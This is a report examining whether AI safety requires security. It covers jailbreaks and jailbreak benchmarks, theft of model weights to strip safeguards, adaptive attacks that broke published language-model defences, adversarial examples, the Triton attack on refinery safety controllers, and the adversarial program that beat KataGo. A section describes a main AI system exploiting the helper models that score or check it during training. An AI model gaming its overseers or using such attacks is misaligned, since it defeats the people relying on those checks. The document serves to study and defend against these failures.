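# Whether AI safety requires security

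## What the claim says and what would refute it

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing unacceptable harm. AI security is the study of how to protect those systems from people who want to subvert, alter or steal them. The two fields developed largely separately, and funders have sometimes kept them separate on purpose. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites a US National Science Foundation safety programme that expressly excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. Many researchers nevertheless hold that safety requires security, meaning that an AI system that cannot withstand deliberate attack is not safe, however well it behaves otherwise. Safety engineers in industry had a slogan to that effect before it was applied to chatbots.

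Writers on this subject use its terms inconsistently. In this report, *safety* means the absence of unacceptable harm from a system under the conditions in which people use it. *Security* means a system's ability to keep working as intended, and to stay under its owner's control, when someone tries to subvert, alter or steal it. An *attacker* is a person or AI system that deliberately searches for a way to make a system fail. *Adversarial robustness* means correct behaviour even on inputs that an attacker has chosen to cause failure. It is narrower than security, because a perfectly robust model is still insecure if someone can steal a copy.

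Judging a system's security requires a *threat model*, a statement of who the attacker is, what it wants, and what it can see and do. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, distinguishes three kinds of attacker by their access to the system. A black-box attacker has only a general idea of the system, a grey-box attacker can also send it queries, and a white-box attacker has the source code and the *weights*, the learned numbers that make up a model. A model that resists a grey-box attacker might still fail against a white-box one.

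### The argument and its weak points

Set out in steps, the argument is short.

1. A safe system causes no unacceptable harm under its conditions of use.
2. Those conditions include attackers.
3. A successful attack can cause unacceptable harm.

Therefore a safe system must resist attack.

Safety in this sense concerns risk, so "can" in premise 3 has to mean that harmful attacks are likely enough, and bad enough, to be unacceptable. Few people would call an insecure system safe just because it had run for years without being attacked, just as few would call a theatre without fire exits safe because it had never burned. There is no settled threshold for unacceptable risk, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls for clearer guidance on how evidence about robustness should affect which risks to accept. "Resist" is also loose, since a developer could do it by keeping attackers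 away from the system, hardening the system itself, or letting some attacks succeed and limiting the damage.

Some critics reject the definition in premise 1. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define AI safety as the avoidance of unintended harmful outcomes and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks. They compare the difference to protecting a message. A checksum catches random noise, but a forger can alter the message and recompute the checksum, so detecting forgery requires cryptography and a secret key. By these definitions, a car that drives well in ordinary traffic may be safe even if it can be hacked remotely, and "safety requires security" starts to look like a confusion of two subjects.

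I think this is mostly a dispute about words. Lin and colleagues describe the crash of a hijacked car as a safety failure and call security a prerequisite for safety. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) takes a broader view of safety, listing malicious use among the risks of AI alongside malfunctions and systemic risks. Anyone who prefers the narrow definition can restate the claim as "avoiding harm requires security" without losing anything important.

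Premise 2, that attackers are present, is a factual claim and sometimes false. Vandenburgh (2023) gives a philosophical version of this objection in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, which asks when a user can *know* that a model's output is correct. He borrows a condition from the theory of knowledge that is also called "safety" and requires that a belief could not easily have been false. By that test, an attack counts against a model only if it could easily happen where the model is deployed, so blocking the attacker's access would work as well as making the model robust. This seems right, but blocking access is itself a security measure. The objection therefore refutes the thesis that every safe model must be adversarially robust, but not the thesis that somebody must keep the attackers out. The only systems to which the argument doesn't apply are those that no one has both the means and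 the motive to attack.

The active disagreement has been over premise 3, the size of the harm. Language models come with *safeguards*, such as trained refusals, that are meant to stop them from giving harmful help, and a *jailbreak* is an input that gets a user past them. Qi and colleagues respond to critics who say that a jailbroken model's advice on building a bomb is naive and impractical, and that jailbreaks therefore pose no practical hazard. They argue that the safeguard is a critical property of the system, that breaking it is a security failure whatever follows, and that studying such failures now prepares developers for more dangerous models. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it concedes the critics' point about premise 3, because they already say that jailbreaks are security failures with trivial consequences.

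The complaint has weakened with time, though. According to Bengio and colleagues, multiple companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Premise 3 can be false of one model and true of its successor. Whether it is true also depends on how much harm one will accept. The FAR.AI post sets a deliberately low bar, counting robustness as "solved" if nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. Robustness would meet that standard even if attackers permanently tricked AI systems into handing over 10% more resources in a trade.

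Other common objections don't challenge any of the premises. *Safetywashing* (2024), a paper on whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability, collects arguments for and against work on adversarial robustness and finds both sides' arguments unhelpful. One argument against it is that robustness will arrive automatically as models become more intelligent. If so, developers will meet the requirement without separate work, but it remains a requirement. (In the paper's own results, some robustness benchmarks may largely track general capability, while others seem to measure something else.) Another argument, that malicious use is a distraction because sufficiently advanced AI would kill everyone no matter who built it, is about which danger is larger.

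### Necessary, helpful, sufficient

If AI safety requires security, no insecure system is safe. A single system that attackers can break without causing unacceptable harm would refute that claim, but it would not refute the weaker claim that security helps make systems safe. A post from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defends roughly the weaker claim, arguing that securing AI systems cannot guarantee that they are safe but lowers the chance that someone will deliberately misuse them. Qi and colleagues come closer to the stronger claim when they write that security can "oftentimes" be a precondition of safety, though they also say that a breach need not lead to harm.

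Hardly anyone claims that security is *sufficient* for AI safety. Lin and colleagues give the example of a medical system that is secure against data breaches but still unsafe because its judgements are biased.

Whether security should take priority over safety is a separate question from whether safety requires it. In *Why Security Comes First*, Brundage calls better security at AI companies "even more urgent than safety", partly because he thinks that the incentives for it are weaker and that later AI systems could more plausibly take over safety research than some aspects of security. Someone could accept all of this and still think that some insecure systems are safe.

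### Three claims under one slogan

People who say that safety requires security may be talking about the inputs a system receives, the custody of the model, or the tools its developers use to check it. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

The claim about inputs is that a deployed system must behave acceptably on whatever an attacker sends it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* takes this view when it classes jailbreaks as egregious *safety* failures. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats baseline safety and jailbreak robustness as related but separate properties. It describes an earlier version of the benchmark in which testers gave a system a set of safety prompts, first unmodified and then rewritten using known jailbreak techniques, and scored both sets of responses by the same criteria. The loss of safety between the two runs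 is called the "Resilience Gap". A large gap shows that the ordinary score would mislead anyone deploying the system among hostile users, but it does not measure how much damage those users could do. If attackers could regularly break a system but do little damage with it, the claim about inputs would still fail for that system.

The claim about custody is that developers must protect the weights and the training data. In *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk on defending advanced models against capable thieves, Lahav and Nevo argue that someone with access to a system can remove many of its safeguards fairly easily. A solution to alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its operators want, would therefore not survive a successful break-in. Lahav concludes that "you can't be safe if you're not secure". Resistance to jailbreaks does not help here, because the thief does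 not need to persuade the model of anything. CSET observes that anyone with enough computing power can run or further train an exact copy of a model whether its developer lost the weights or published them, so the reasoning also applies to published weights. A model too weak to do serious harm in anyone's hands would refute the claim, as would safeguards that whoever obtained the weights could not remove. Training data needs protection too, because an attacker who tampers with it can plant faulty behaviour before the model is deployed.

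The third claim concerns *helper systems*, AI systems that developers use to train or check the *main system*, the one they intend to deploy. A helper might score the main system's answers during training. If some bad answers fool the helper into giving high scores, training will push the main system towards those answers. The attacker in this case is the main system, and cutting the network cable does not help, because the helper has to examine the main system to do its job. The attacker need not act deliberately, since search alone can find answers that fool the helper. This fits poorly with the definition given above. The FAR.AI post notes that the "adversary" may simply be the optimisation procedure that adjusts the main system's weights.

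FAR.AI's post endorses one of these claims more firmly than another. The organization expects many alignment methods to fail if the main system can exploit the helpers, but says that an aligned main system would not necessarily be dangerous if outsiders could exploit it. According to the post, *fault-tolerant* alignment, a method that still works when some of its components are vulnerable, would refute the claim about helpers. The post recommends research on such methods.

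### One failure in a million

Ordinary safety testing samples inputs, whereas an attacker searches among them. The difference can be made exact.

Write p(x) for the probability that a system fails on input x. The *average-case* failure rate, r, is the mean of p(x) over the inputs that ordinary users send. If n such inputs arrive independently, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

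The *worst-case* failure probability is the largest value of p(x) over all inputs that the threat model allows the attacker to send. If the system always responds to a given input in the same way, p(x) is either 0 or 1, so the worst case is 1 if the attacker can send any input that causes a failure, however rare that input is, and 0 otherwise.

Take a system that fails on average once in a million ordinary inputs, so that r = 0.000001.

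| Independent ordinary inputs | Chance of at least one failure | Expected number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 3,000,000 | 95% | 3 |

If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, a million attempts will produce one failure on average, but the chance of no failures is about 37%.

The system in the table would get through a test of a thousand inputs without a failure 99.9% of the time. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) states that random testing needs at least 1/ε trials to be confident that a failure rate is below ε. A carmaker that wanted to confirm fewer than one crash per hundred million miles would have to drive at least a hundred million miles. Language models face the same problem even without an attacker. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues,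 2025) notes that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. The system in the table would fail about a thousand times in a billion queries.

An attacker changes the calculation by not sampling inputs at random. Qi and colleagues write that a route to failure that accident triggers once in a million times "might be 100% exploited by an attacker controlling the route". That depends on how the one-in-a-million rate arises. If one input in a million fails every time, an attacker who finds that input can cause a failure at will. If every input fails with a probability of one in a million, no input is better than any other, and the attacker can only keep trying, like everybody else. Uesato and colleagues state the general rule that the quickest way to produce a failure is to repeat the input with the highest probability of failure,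 p(x), which takes 1/p(x) attempts on average. The attacker's advantage therefore depends on how unevenly the failures are spread across inputs.

Uesato and colleagues measured how large that advantage was for two simulated agents, one driving a car and one keeping a humanoid body upright. They trained a second network to predict which starting conditions would lead to failure, using records from earlier in each agent's training, when it was less skilled. They then tested the agent on the conditions the network rated most dangerous first. In the median case, random testing needed about 110,000 episodes to make the humanoid fall, and the guided search needed 33. For the car, the figures were 1,000 and 5. Even including the time to train the predictor, the guided search was 61 times faster than random testing for the humanoid and 27 times faster for the car. The method relies on an agent failing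 in much the same ways as its earlier versions did, and most outside attackers would not have the training records. However, a real attacker could also use starting conditions that would not come up in ordinary use, which the researchers excluded from their search.

Jones and colleagues found a similar unevenness in language models, where the risk often came from the few queries with the highest failure probabilities. Those probabilities grew predictably enough with the number of queries that 900 queries could be used to forecast the highest failure probability among 90,000. For queries seeking dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of such forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. But the simulated attackers in these misuse tests did not adapt, so the forecasts do not cover someone who learns from each refusal and changes approach.

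Developers can respond by removing the inputs that cause failures, by narrowing what an attacker can send, or by making the search slow and expensive. CSET suggests limiting how many queries a user can make in a given period. Slowing the search helps less once somebody has published its results, because later attackers can start from those. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also from FAR.AI, tests frontier models, the most capable of the day, against jailbreaks that are already widely accessible. To meet its minimal standard, developers must deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards against a designated set of these jailbreaks, covering cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Multiple frontier models did not meet the standard.

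## How safety engineers came to the claim, from 2010

Industrial safety engineers encountered the difference between accidents and attacks before AI developers did. In 2010 researchers discovered Stuxnet, malicious software that reportedly damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme by altering the code that controlled them. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the first newsworthy malware to target industrial control systems to cause physical damage. Stuxnet could also spread on removable drives into networks with no outside connection. Engineers call this separation an *air gap*, and many had relied on it for protection.

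Until then, safety engineers had mostly left attackers to another profession. Bieder and Pettersen Gould, in *The Coupling of Safety and Security* (2020), trace the division to the Cold War, when "security" meant protecting the state from other states. Civilian industries dealt with it only to the extent that they contributed to national defence. Until the attacks of September 2001, regulators and managers gave much less attention to security threats than to accidents. The division persists in daily work. At airports, for example, security screeners and safety staff have different training and use different technologies.

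Older equipment also gave engineers less reason to worry. StJohn-Green and Wetherill (2019), in *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe*, point out that an engineer could follow the wires in a panel of electrical relays to work out what it would do. Nobody could reprogram such a panel from another country. From the 1970s, digital controllers replaced the relays, and later controllers came with network connections and more software than one person could fully understand.

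Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, concluded that safety engineers had to stop treating their systems as immune to attack. Builders of safety systems were using ordinary commercial hardware and standard communication protocols, and the air gap that supposedly isolated these systems often did not exist. They reported that stakeholders were beginning to argue that "if it's not secure, it's not safe", and they contributed a method for finding which parts of a system's safety argument depend on nobody attacking it.

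### What an attacker does to a safety case

The method starts from a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Military systems, offshore oil, railways and the nuclear industry all require one.

A safety case consists of claims about the system, evidence such as test results or analysis of the source code, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. A claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for any single test to settle, so engineers split it into smaller claims until evidence can support or refute each one. Netkachova and Bloomfield (2016), in an article also called *Security-Informed Safety*, add that a claim without justification becomes an assumption. Many safety cases contain an unstated assumption that the system's surroundings are benign.

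Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud worked through a skeleton case for a device such as a smart sensor or a medical infusion pump. Its top claim is that the device, once deployed, delivers its service acceptably. That divides into a claim about the present and a claim about the future. The claim about the present requires that the device is properly configured, that its users are trained, and that the purchased device is sound. Evaluators usually examine a specimen, so this last condition requires both that the specimen was sound and that the supply chain delivers an equivalent device.

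They then asked how an attacker would affect each claim, looked for security measures that could restore the claim, and checked how those measures would affect the design. An attacker doesn't change the hazards, since an overdose is equally dangerous whoever causes it, but does change the likelihood that a hazard leads to an accident.

| Claim in the original case | What changes once there is an attacker |
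|---|---|
| The deployed device delivers its service acceptably | The case must describe the attackers and their resources, and show that the device does not leak useful secrets or help attacks on itself or others |
| It will remain acceptable | Future events include malicious ones, and protections weaken as attackers improve |
| Configuration and training are adequate | The claim stands, but it now covers access to configuration tools and users' awareness of security |
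| The supply chain delivers an equivalent device | The claim stands, but somebody may have altered the device on the way |
| Engineers have dealt with vulnerabilities and hazards | Software tools may insert malicious code or deliberately fail to report what they find |

By the end, a significant portion of the case had to address security explicitly. The exercise is an illustration and provides no attack rates, but it shows that an engineer cannot fix an ordinary safety case just by adding a paragraph on security.

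A full assessment takes eight steps. The assessors fix the scope, identify threats, refine their model of the system to suit those threats, and make a preliminary risk analysis. They then work out specific attack scenarios, rank them, giving most attention to those with large consequences, reconsider the defences and the threats assumed at the start, and report the results. The safety case develops alongside the assessment.

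In a later *Security-Informed Safety* paper on devices for nuclear plants and similar sites, Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues graded the attackers too, on a five-level scale. The lowest level is someone with no access to the system who runs programs that others wrote, and the highest is an expert who can build new tools and test rigs, coordinate several attacks and influence expert insiders. Their answer to the supply-chain problem is to buy devices at random or anonymously so that the supplier does not know where they are going.

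The same discipline applies to people who claim to have hacked a system. In 2013 the security researcher Hugo Teso used a flight simulator to argue that he could hijack an aeroplane with an Android phone. Netkachova and Bloomfield reply that a proper safety case would have shown how his simulator differed from the certified systems on a real aircraft.

### Two protection layers on one network

According to StJohn-Green and Wetherill, the usual reliability calculations assume that the plant and its controls do not materially change, that components fail independently and at random, and that the people involved are honest. An attacker can violate all three assumptions at once. The calculations depend most on independence, because safety engineers rely on several barriers, each of which should work when another fails.

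Suppose that a plant has two protection layers, and that each fails once in 100 *demands*, the occasions on which the plant needs it to act. Call the failures A and B. The probability that both layers fail on the same demand is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A).

If the failures are independent, the second term is P(B), and the result is 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10,000. But if both layers are on a network that an attacker has entered, someone who can disable one layer can disable the other. The second term then rises towards 1, and the result rises towards one in 100, the same as with a single layer.

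Let q be the probability that an attacker has disabled both layers when a demand arrives. The probability of a double failure becomes

q + (1 − q)/10,000.

The table also shows what happens if the owner adds a third layer with the same failure rate, on the same network and equally open to the attacker.

| Probability q that the attacker has disabled every layer | Two layers all fail | Three layers all fail |
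|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 5,000 | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 910 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | every time | every time |

The third layer makes the plant a hundred times safer against random faults, but it makes almost no difference against an attacker who disables the plant's protection on one demand in a thousand, because the total probability of failure can never fall below that rate, q.

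Engineers already allow for shared causes of failure, such as a common power supply, and in principle an attacker is another such cause. But q is hard to estimate. Engineers have records of how often components fail, and investigators publish the design weaknesses behind accidents. Software vendors often keep a flaw secret until they can fix it, with good reason, and q can jump as soon as somebody finds a new flaw. Safety engineers also draw *fault trees*, diagrams of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. The security equivalent is an attack tree. StJohn-Green and Wetherill say nobody can show that an attack tree is complete, because it depends on its makers' imagination.

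An attacker can also create the demand on a safety system. StJohn-Green and Wetherill imagine a disgruntled employee who makes a storage tank overflow by compromising both the controls that fill it and the safety system that should stop the filling. If a tank needs its protection once in ten years, a calculation that assumes independent failures gives one overflow in 100,000 years, but that figure doesn't apply to an attacker who can cause the overflow at will.

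### The Triton attack

In 2017 attackers used malware known as Triton to directly target a protection layer at a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia. The layer was a Schneider Electric *safety instrumented system*, a set of controllers that shuts down an industrial process when conditions become dangerous. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) names the refinery as Petro Rabigh, although Jeffries and colleagues write that no third party had confidently identified the victim.

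The attackers had been on the company's office network for at least a year before they reached the safety controllers. In June 2017 the safety system shut down. Engineers ran tests and took a controller back to the laboratory, but they found nothing very unusual, E&E News reported, and the plant restarted. On the evening of 4 August two emergency shutdown systems stopped part of the complex, though the control-room staff saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. Investigators found the malware only after this second shutdown.

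Triton could rewrite the controllers' logic to let a dangerous condition continue. It failed because the altered code did not pass an internal check, and the controllers halted the process safely. StJohn-Green and Wetherill suggest that a mistake by the attackers set off the integrity checks in the triple-redundant system. The owner lost production and money, but there was no physical damage. The US Department of Justice later announced the indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at an institute affiliated with the Russian defence ministry.

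The attack was easier because the refinery's owner had not properly separated the safety network from the others, and because poor security practices left the controllers open to reprogramming. Later technical analysis also found a previously unknown flaw in the controllers' firmware, although the security company Dragos had written in *TRISIS Malware* (2017) that the malware used no inherent vulnerability in Schneider's products.

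Triton establishes the factual premise that somebody has both the means and the motive to attack a safety system. It is much weaker evidence about how often such attacks occur or succeed. Dragos judged the malware highly targeted and unlikely to pose an immediate threat to Schneider's other customers. Nobody was hurt at the refinery, but Jeffries and colleagues report that researchers have since confirmed in test environments that the malware could do what its makers intended.

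A redundancy check stopped the plant, which shows that fault tolerance can catch an attacker as well as a broken part. A defender of conventional safety engineering could therefore count the episode as a success. But the check worked because the attackers made a mistake, and a safety case cannot rely on the next attackers making the same one. The shutdown in June reflects worse on this approach, because the engineers treated it as a component fault, as people trained on random failures naturally would, and so the attackers had two more months.

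After the attack, at least one vendor advised its customers not to leave safety systems permanently connected to the control network. Jeffries and colleagues also recommend barriers that an intruder cannot reprogram, such as pressure relief valves and dikes around hazardous material.

### Preventing losses whatever their cause

Some researchers treat safety and security as a single problem of keeping a whole system, including its software, operators and management, within safe limits. In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) argue that both professions exist to prevent losses. They want security analysts to spend less effort on threats and more on the structure that lets a system enter a vulnerable state. Their method, STPA-Sec, extends a technique for analysing accidental hazards.

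The analysts first list the losses that the system's owners cannot accept, then the states of the system that could lead to those losses. They draw a diagram of who or what sends commands to each part, and what information comes back. For each command, they ask whether it could be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong moment, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Last, they work out how each dangerous case could arise, and this is the only stage at which they consider attackers.

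If an aircraft's brakes are meant to engage automatically after landing, it is dangerous for the controller not to send the braking command. An engineer doing a conventional analysis might trace this failure to a broken sensor, or to wheels that skid on a wet runway and so give a false reading. A security analyst would add the possibility that somebody has forged or blocked the wheel-speed signal. The hazard and much of the remedy are the same whether the cause is accidental or deliberate.

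This approach suits the Stuxnet attack well. The centrifuges must never spin above a certain speed. A mechanical limiter would physically prevent them from doing so whether the bad command came from a broken gauge, a confused operator or a saboteur, so engineers would not need to know the cause.

Intent matters again when a design makes the dangerous state improbable rather than impossible. Two networked protection layers protect adequately against random faults but poorly against an intruder, even though the loss is the same. StJohn-Green and Wetherill raise the related objection that, although top-down analysis can improve a design, engineers arguably still need to deal with the particular vulnerabilities found during decades of operation.

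### Accidents without attackers

Most objections from engineers concern accidents that security does not prevent. Control Global's *Secure-by-design is not the same as safe-by-design* (2024), a trade-press column, describes a phone app that controlled insulin pumps. The app kept crashing, and the phone's operating system kept restarting it. The constant Bluetooth traffic drained the batteries until the pumps shut down and stopped delivering insulin. By April 2024 there were 224 reported injuries. According to the column, the app and pump were secure and the vendor had run security tests. The column also describes two reported injuries from a heart pump that could stop unexpectedly when someone reconnected it to a controller, and eight from a surgical robot with a calibration error.

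These cases show that a secure device can be unsafe, which hardly anyone denies. They better support an argument about which risks to address first. Netkachova and Bloomfield, who are not sceptical about security, counted only three public examples by 2016 of targeted intrusions that had led to outages or physical damage: Stuxnet, an attack on a German steelworks, and an attack on Ukraine's power grid that cut off 80,000 customers in December 2015. An engineer with a fixed budget might well prevent more injuries by fixing the battery problem than by hardening the Bluetooth link, although a pump that any passer-by could reprogram would still be unsafe.

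### Doors, patches and secrets

Security can also make a system less safe. For example, a fire exit must open for anyone who needs to get out, but security requires the same door to stay shut to intruders. If the lock releases when the power fails, people can escape from a fire, but a burglar can also get in by cutting the power.

Industrial systems have the same conflict. Railways and power plants often stop when something goes wrong, because stopping is usually the safe thing to do. Netkachova and Bloomfield observe that this makes them relatively easy to shut down, since an attacker only has to trigger the safety response. Even a failed attack can cause a shutdown, as the refinery's owner found.

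Software updates divide the professions most sharply, because security engineers want to fix a known vulnerability immediately, while safety engineers need time to assess what else the update changes. Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues warn that safety justification may be too slow for security, and that plant equipment can stay in service for decades while its cryptographic protection weakens. They cite a principle of security engineering called ease of recovery, by which a system's security should not depend on anything that is hard to change. This principle is difficult to apply to a device whose approval depends on it staying unchanged.

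Safety and security can conflict even over publishing what went wrong. Bieder and Pettersen Gould note that safety research aims for maximum openness, while security research may require keeping results confidential.

Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues suggest that the balance between safety and security should vary with circumstances. When the threat is high and the plant is running normally, security may take priority if the safety analysis shows that the extra restrictions are acceptable. When the plant is in trouble and the threat is low, operators may relax security if they have another way of handling the threats. When the plant is in trouble and the threat is high, staff may need a manual override of the security policy, though they call this case very uncertain.

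Standards had only partly caught up when StJohn-Green and Wetherill reviewed them in 2019. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511, which covers safety systems in the process industries, requires companies to carry out a security assessment but doesn't specify what kind or when. The two engineers think a fixed timetable would be wrong anyway, because a newly discovered flaw can make last month's assessment obsolete. IEC 62859, for nuclear plants, goes further by giving examples of conflicts between safety and security and guidance on managing them. Readers could take it to mean that security comes after the safety architecture is settled, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency advises considering both together and repeatedly. The leading security standards for industrial control, including IEC 62443, had no guidance on combining safety and security requirements. Engineers still had no detailed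 procedures and had to use their judgement.

### From control systems to machine learning

The reasoning about independence applies almost unchanged to machine learning. Suppose a developer trains a language model to refuse harmful requests and adds a separate filter, and each misses one harmful request in 100. Both will miss the same request one time in 10,000 only if their failures are independent. Similar training, like the shared network, can make those failures dependent. If the filter is itself a model with similar training, the same wording may get past both, and an attacker will look for that wording.

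Several claims in the infusion-pump case also have close counterparts in AI. A developer who tests one version of a model and releases another needs a reason to think the two are equivalent. Test results from the day of release become less informative as attackers learn, so somebody has to keep checking. Researchers have since adapted the safety case itself to AI training.

The mechanical limiter applies less well to AI. Engineers can write down the speed that a centrifuge must never exceed and build a part that enforces it. They can do something similar when an AI system controls a machine, but no comparable number defines a harmful answer, and no device can take back information that a user has already read. Engineers also cannot trace the workings of a large model as they could trace the wiring of a relay panel.

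Networked controllers are much less opaque, but their opacity still led StJohn-Green and Wetherill to conclude that some advanced technology may not belong in systems important to safety, because engineers do not yet know how to make it safe and secure enough. They think engineers have an ethical duty to say so before building it.

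## Attacks on image classifiers and Go programs, from 2013

According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, the AI safety community often assumed that machine learning systems would naturally become more robust to attack as they grew more capable and general. Researchers have since tested this assumption on image classifiers, Go programs and language models.

### The cat and the guacamole

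An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has altered to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues first described such examples for image classifiers in 2013. The computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows a typical case in a 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A classifier correctly labels a photograph as a tabby cat with 88% confidence. When the photograph is changed in ways that people can hardly see, the classifier labels it as guacamole with 99% confidence.

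Attackers find these changes in much the same way as developers train the model. The *loss* is a number that measures how wrong a model's answer is. Training uses gradient descent, which adjusts each weight to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts each pixel to increase the loss. Researchers usually cap the change so that the picture still looks the same to a person. One common cap lets each colour value in a pixel change by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

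The most successful defence so far, *adversarial training*, builds the attack into the training. Ordinary training looks for the model f with the lowest average loss L over inputs x and their correct labels y:

minimise over f: the average of L(f(x), y).

Adversarial training looks for the model that does best when an attacker has altered every input as damagingly as possible:

minimise over f: the average of [ the maximum over t in T of L(f(t(x)), y) ].

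Here T is the set of changes that an attacker may make without changing the right answer. For each image, the inner step searches T for the most damaging change, and the outer step adjusts the model to withstand it. This takes a lot of computation because the developer has to run an attack throughout training. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) points out that the developer also has to know T in advance, which is a deeper problem. Small changes to pixels are easy to specify, but nobody can list every wording that might mislead a language model, so developers train against the attacks they know and attackers look for others.

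### Defences published and broken

Carlini has spent much of his career breaking other people's defences, and he recorded one case for his talk. The defence had appeared that year at a leading computer security conference. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the defended model classified 92% of unaltered images correctly. When Carlini ran the attack included in the defence's code, accuracy on the images he tested rose to 100%. An attack should lower accuracy, but the one used in the published evaluation worked in the wrong direction. Carlini reversed it by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

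Such mistakes should be easiest to avoid with image classifiers, because anyone who can train one can also attack it automatically. Yet Carlini counts over 9,000 papers in ten years and finds very limited progress. He found that the accuracy of the best defences on CIFAR-10 under a standard set of attacks rose steadily until 2020, then levelled off for four years.

Progress on larger photographs has been better. Zaremba and colleagues cite a 2024 model that classified 71% of images correctly under attack on ImageNet, a much larger collection, with the cap of 4 steps described above. That was over ten percentage points better than earlier work, and it took adversarial training on about five billion examples. The model scored 83.9% without an attacker, so an attacker could still make it misclassify about 13 more images in every 100. Even without an attacker, it was less accurate than the best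 ordinary classifiers, which had reached 91.0% by 2023. FAR.AI's post calls this kind of loss a "robustness tax".

Defences for language models have repeated the early history of image defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language model defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Nasr and colleagues blame the original tests, which often reused fixed lists of old attacks.

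This record shows that robustness is hard to add, but greater capability might still bring it. All these models also make silly mistakes when nobody is attacking them, so perhaps attackers can fool them only because they are not yet good enough. Testing this requires a system far better than people at its job.

### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They expected it to be unusually hard to exploit because it was far stronger than any human player and had learned by playing against itself, so it had faced an opponent trying to beat it in every game. In an idealised form, this kind of training provably arrives at a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo also looks ahead before it moves, and the amount of search is measured in *visits*,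 roughly the number of positions it examines per move. Finally, an attacker in Go can only place a stone or pass, like any other player, whereas an attacker of an image classifier can alter pixels.

The researchers trained a second program to beat KataGo. It had grey-box access, meaning that it could query KataGo's neural network about any position. It started from random play and practised against a frozen copy of KataGo. The researchers trained it only on its own moves so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the attacking program looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It would have learned little from losing every game, so the researchers began with early, weak versions of KataGo, moved on to later ones, and then gradually gave KataGo more search.

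The first attacking program won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. This could be dismissed as a quirk of scoring, since the attacker lost all 1,000 games once the researchers forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result.

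The researchers repeated the training against the protected KataGo. The new attacker used about 14% of KataGo's training computation (10% according to a later paper) and found a weakness unrelated to scoring. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture.

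| KataGo's search per move | Version | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Protected | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | Protected | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | Original | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a good home computer. The last two win rates come from 50 games each, so they are less precise than the others, but they leave little doubt that search alone does not solve the problem.

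The attacking program beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. It must therefore be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo. If it had won by playing better Go, the result would show only that KataGo was not yet perfect.

Other programs share the weakness to some degree. The attacker loses to amateurs, but without further training it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick by studying how the attacker played and then won over 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would make a human professional almost unbeatable. Other players have since used the trick against several other leading programs.

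KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts had used it. As far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited either weakness before a deliberate search revealed it.

### Three attempts at repair

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version, even when that version searched only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further. Still using a ring, it won 47% of 400 games against the patched program at 4,096 visits per move.

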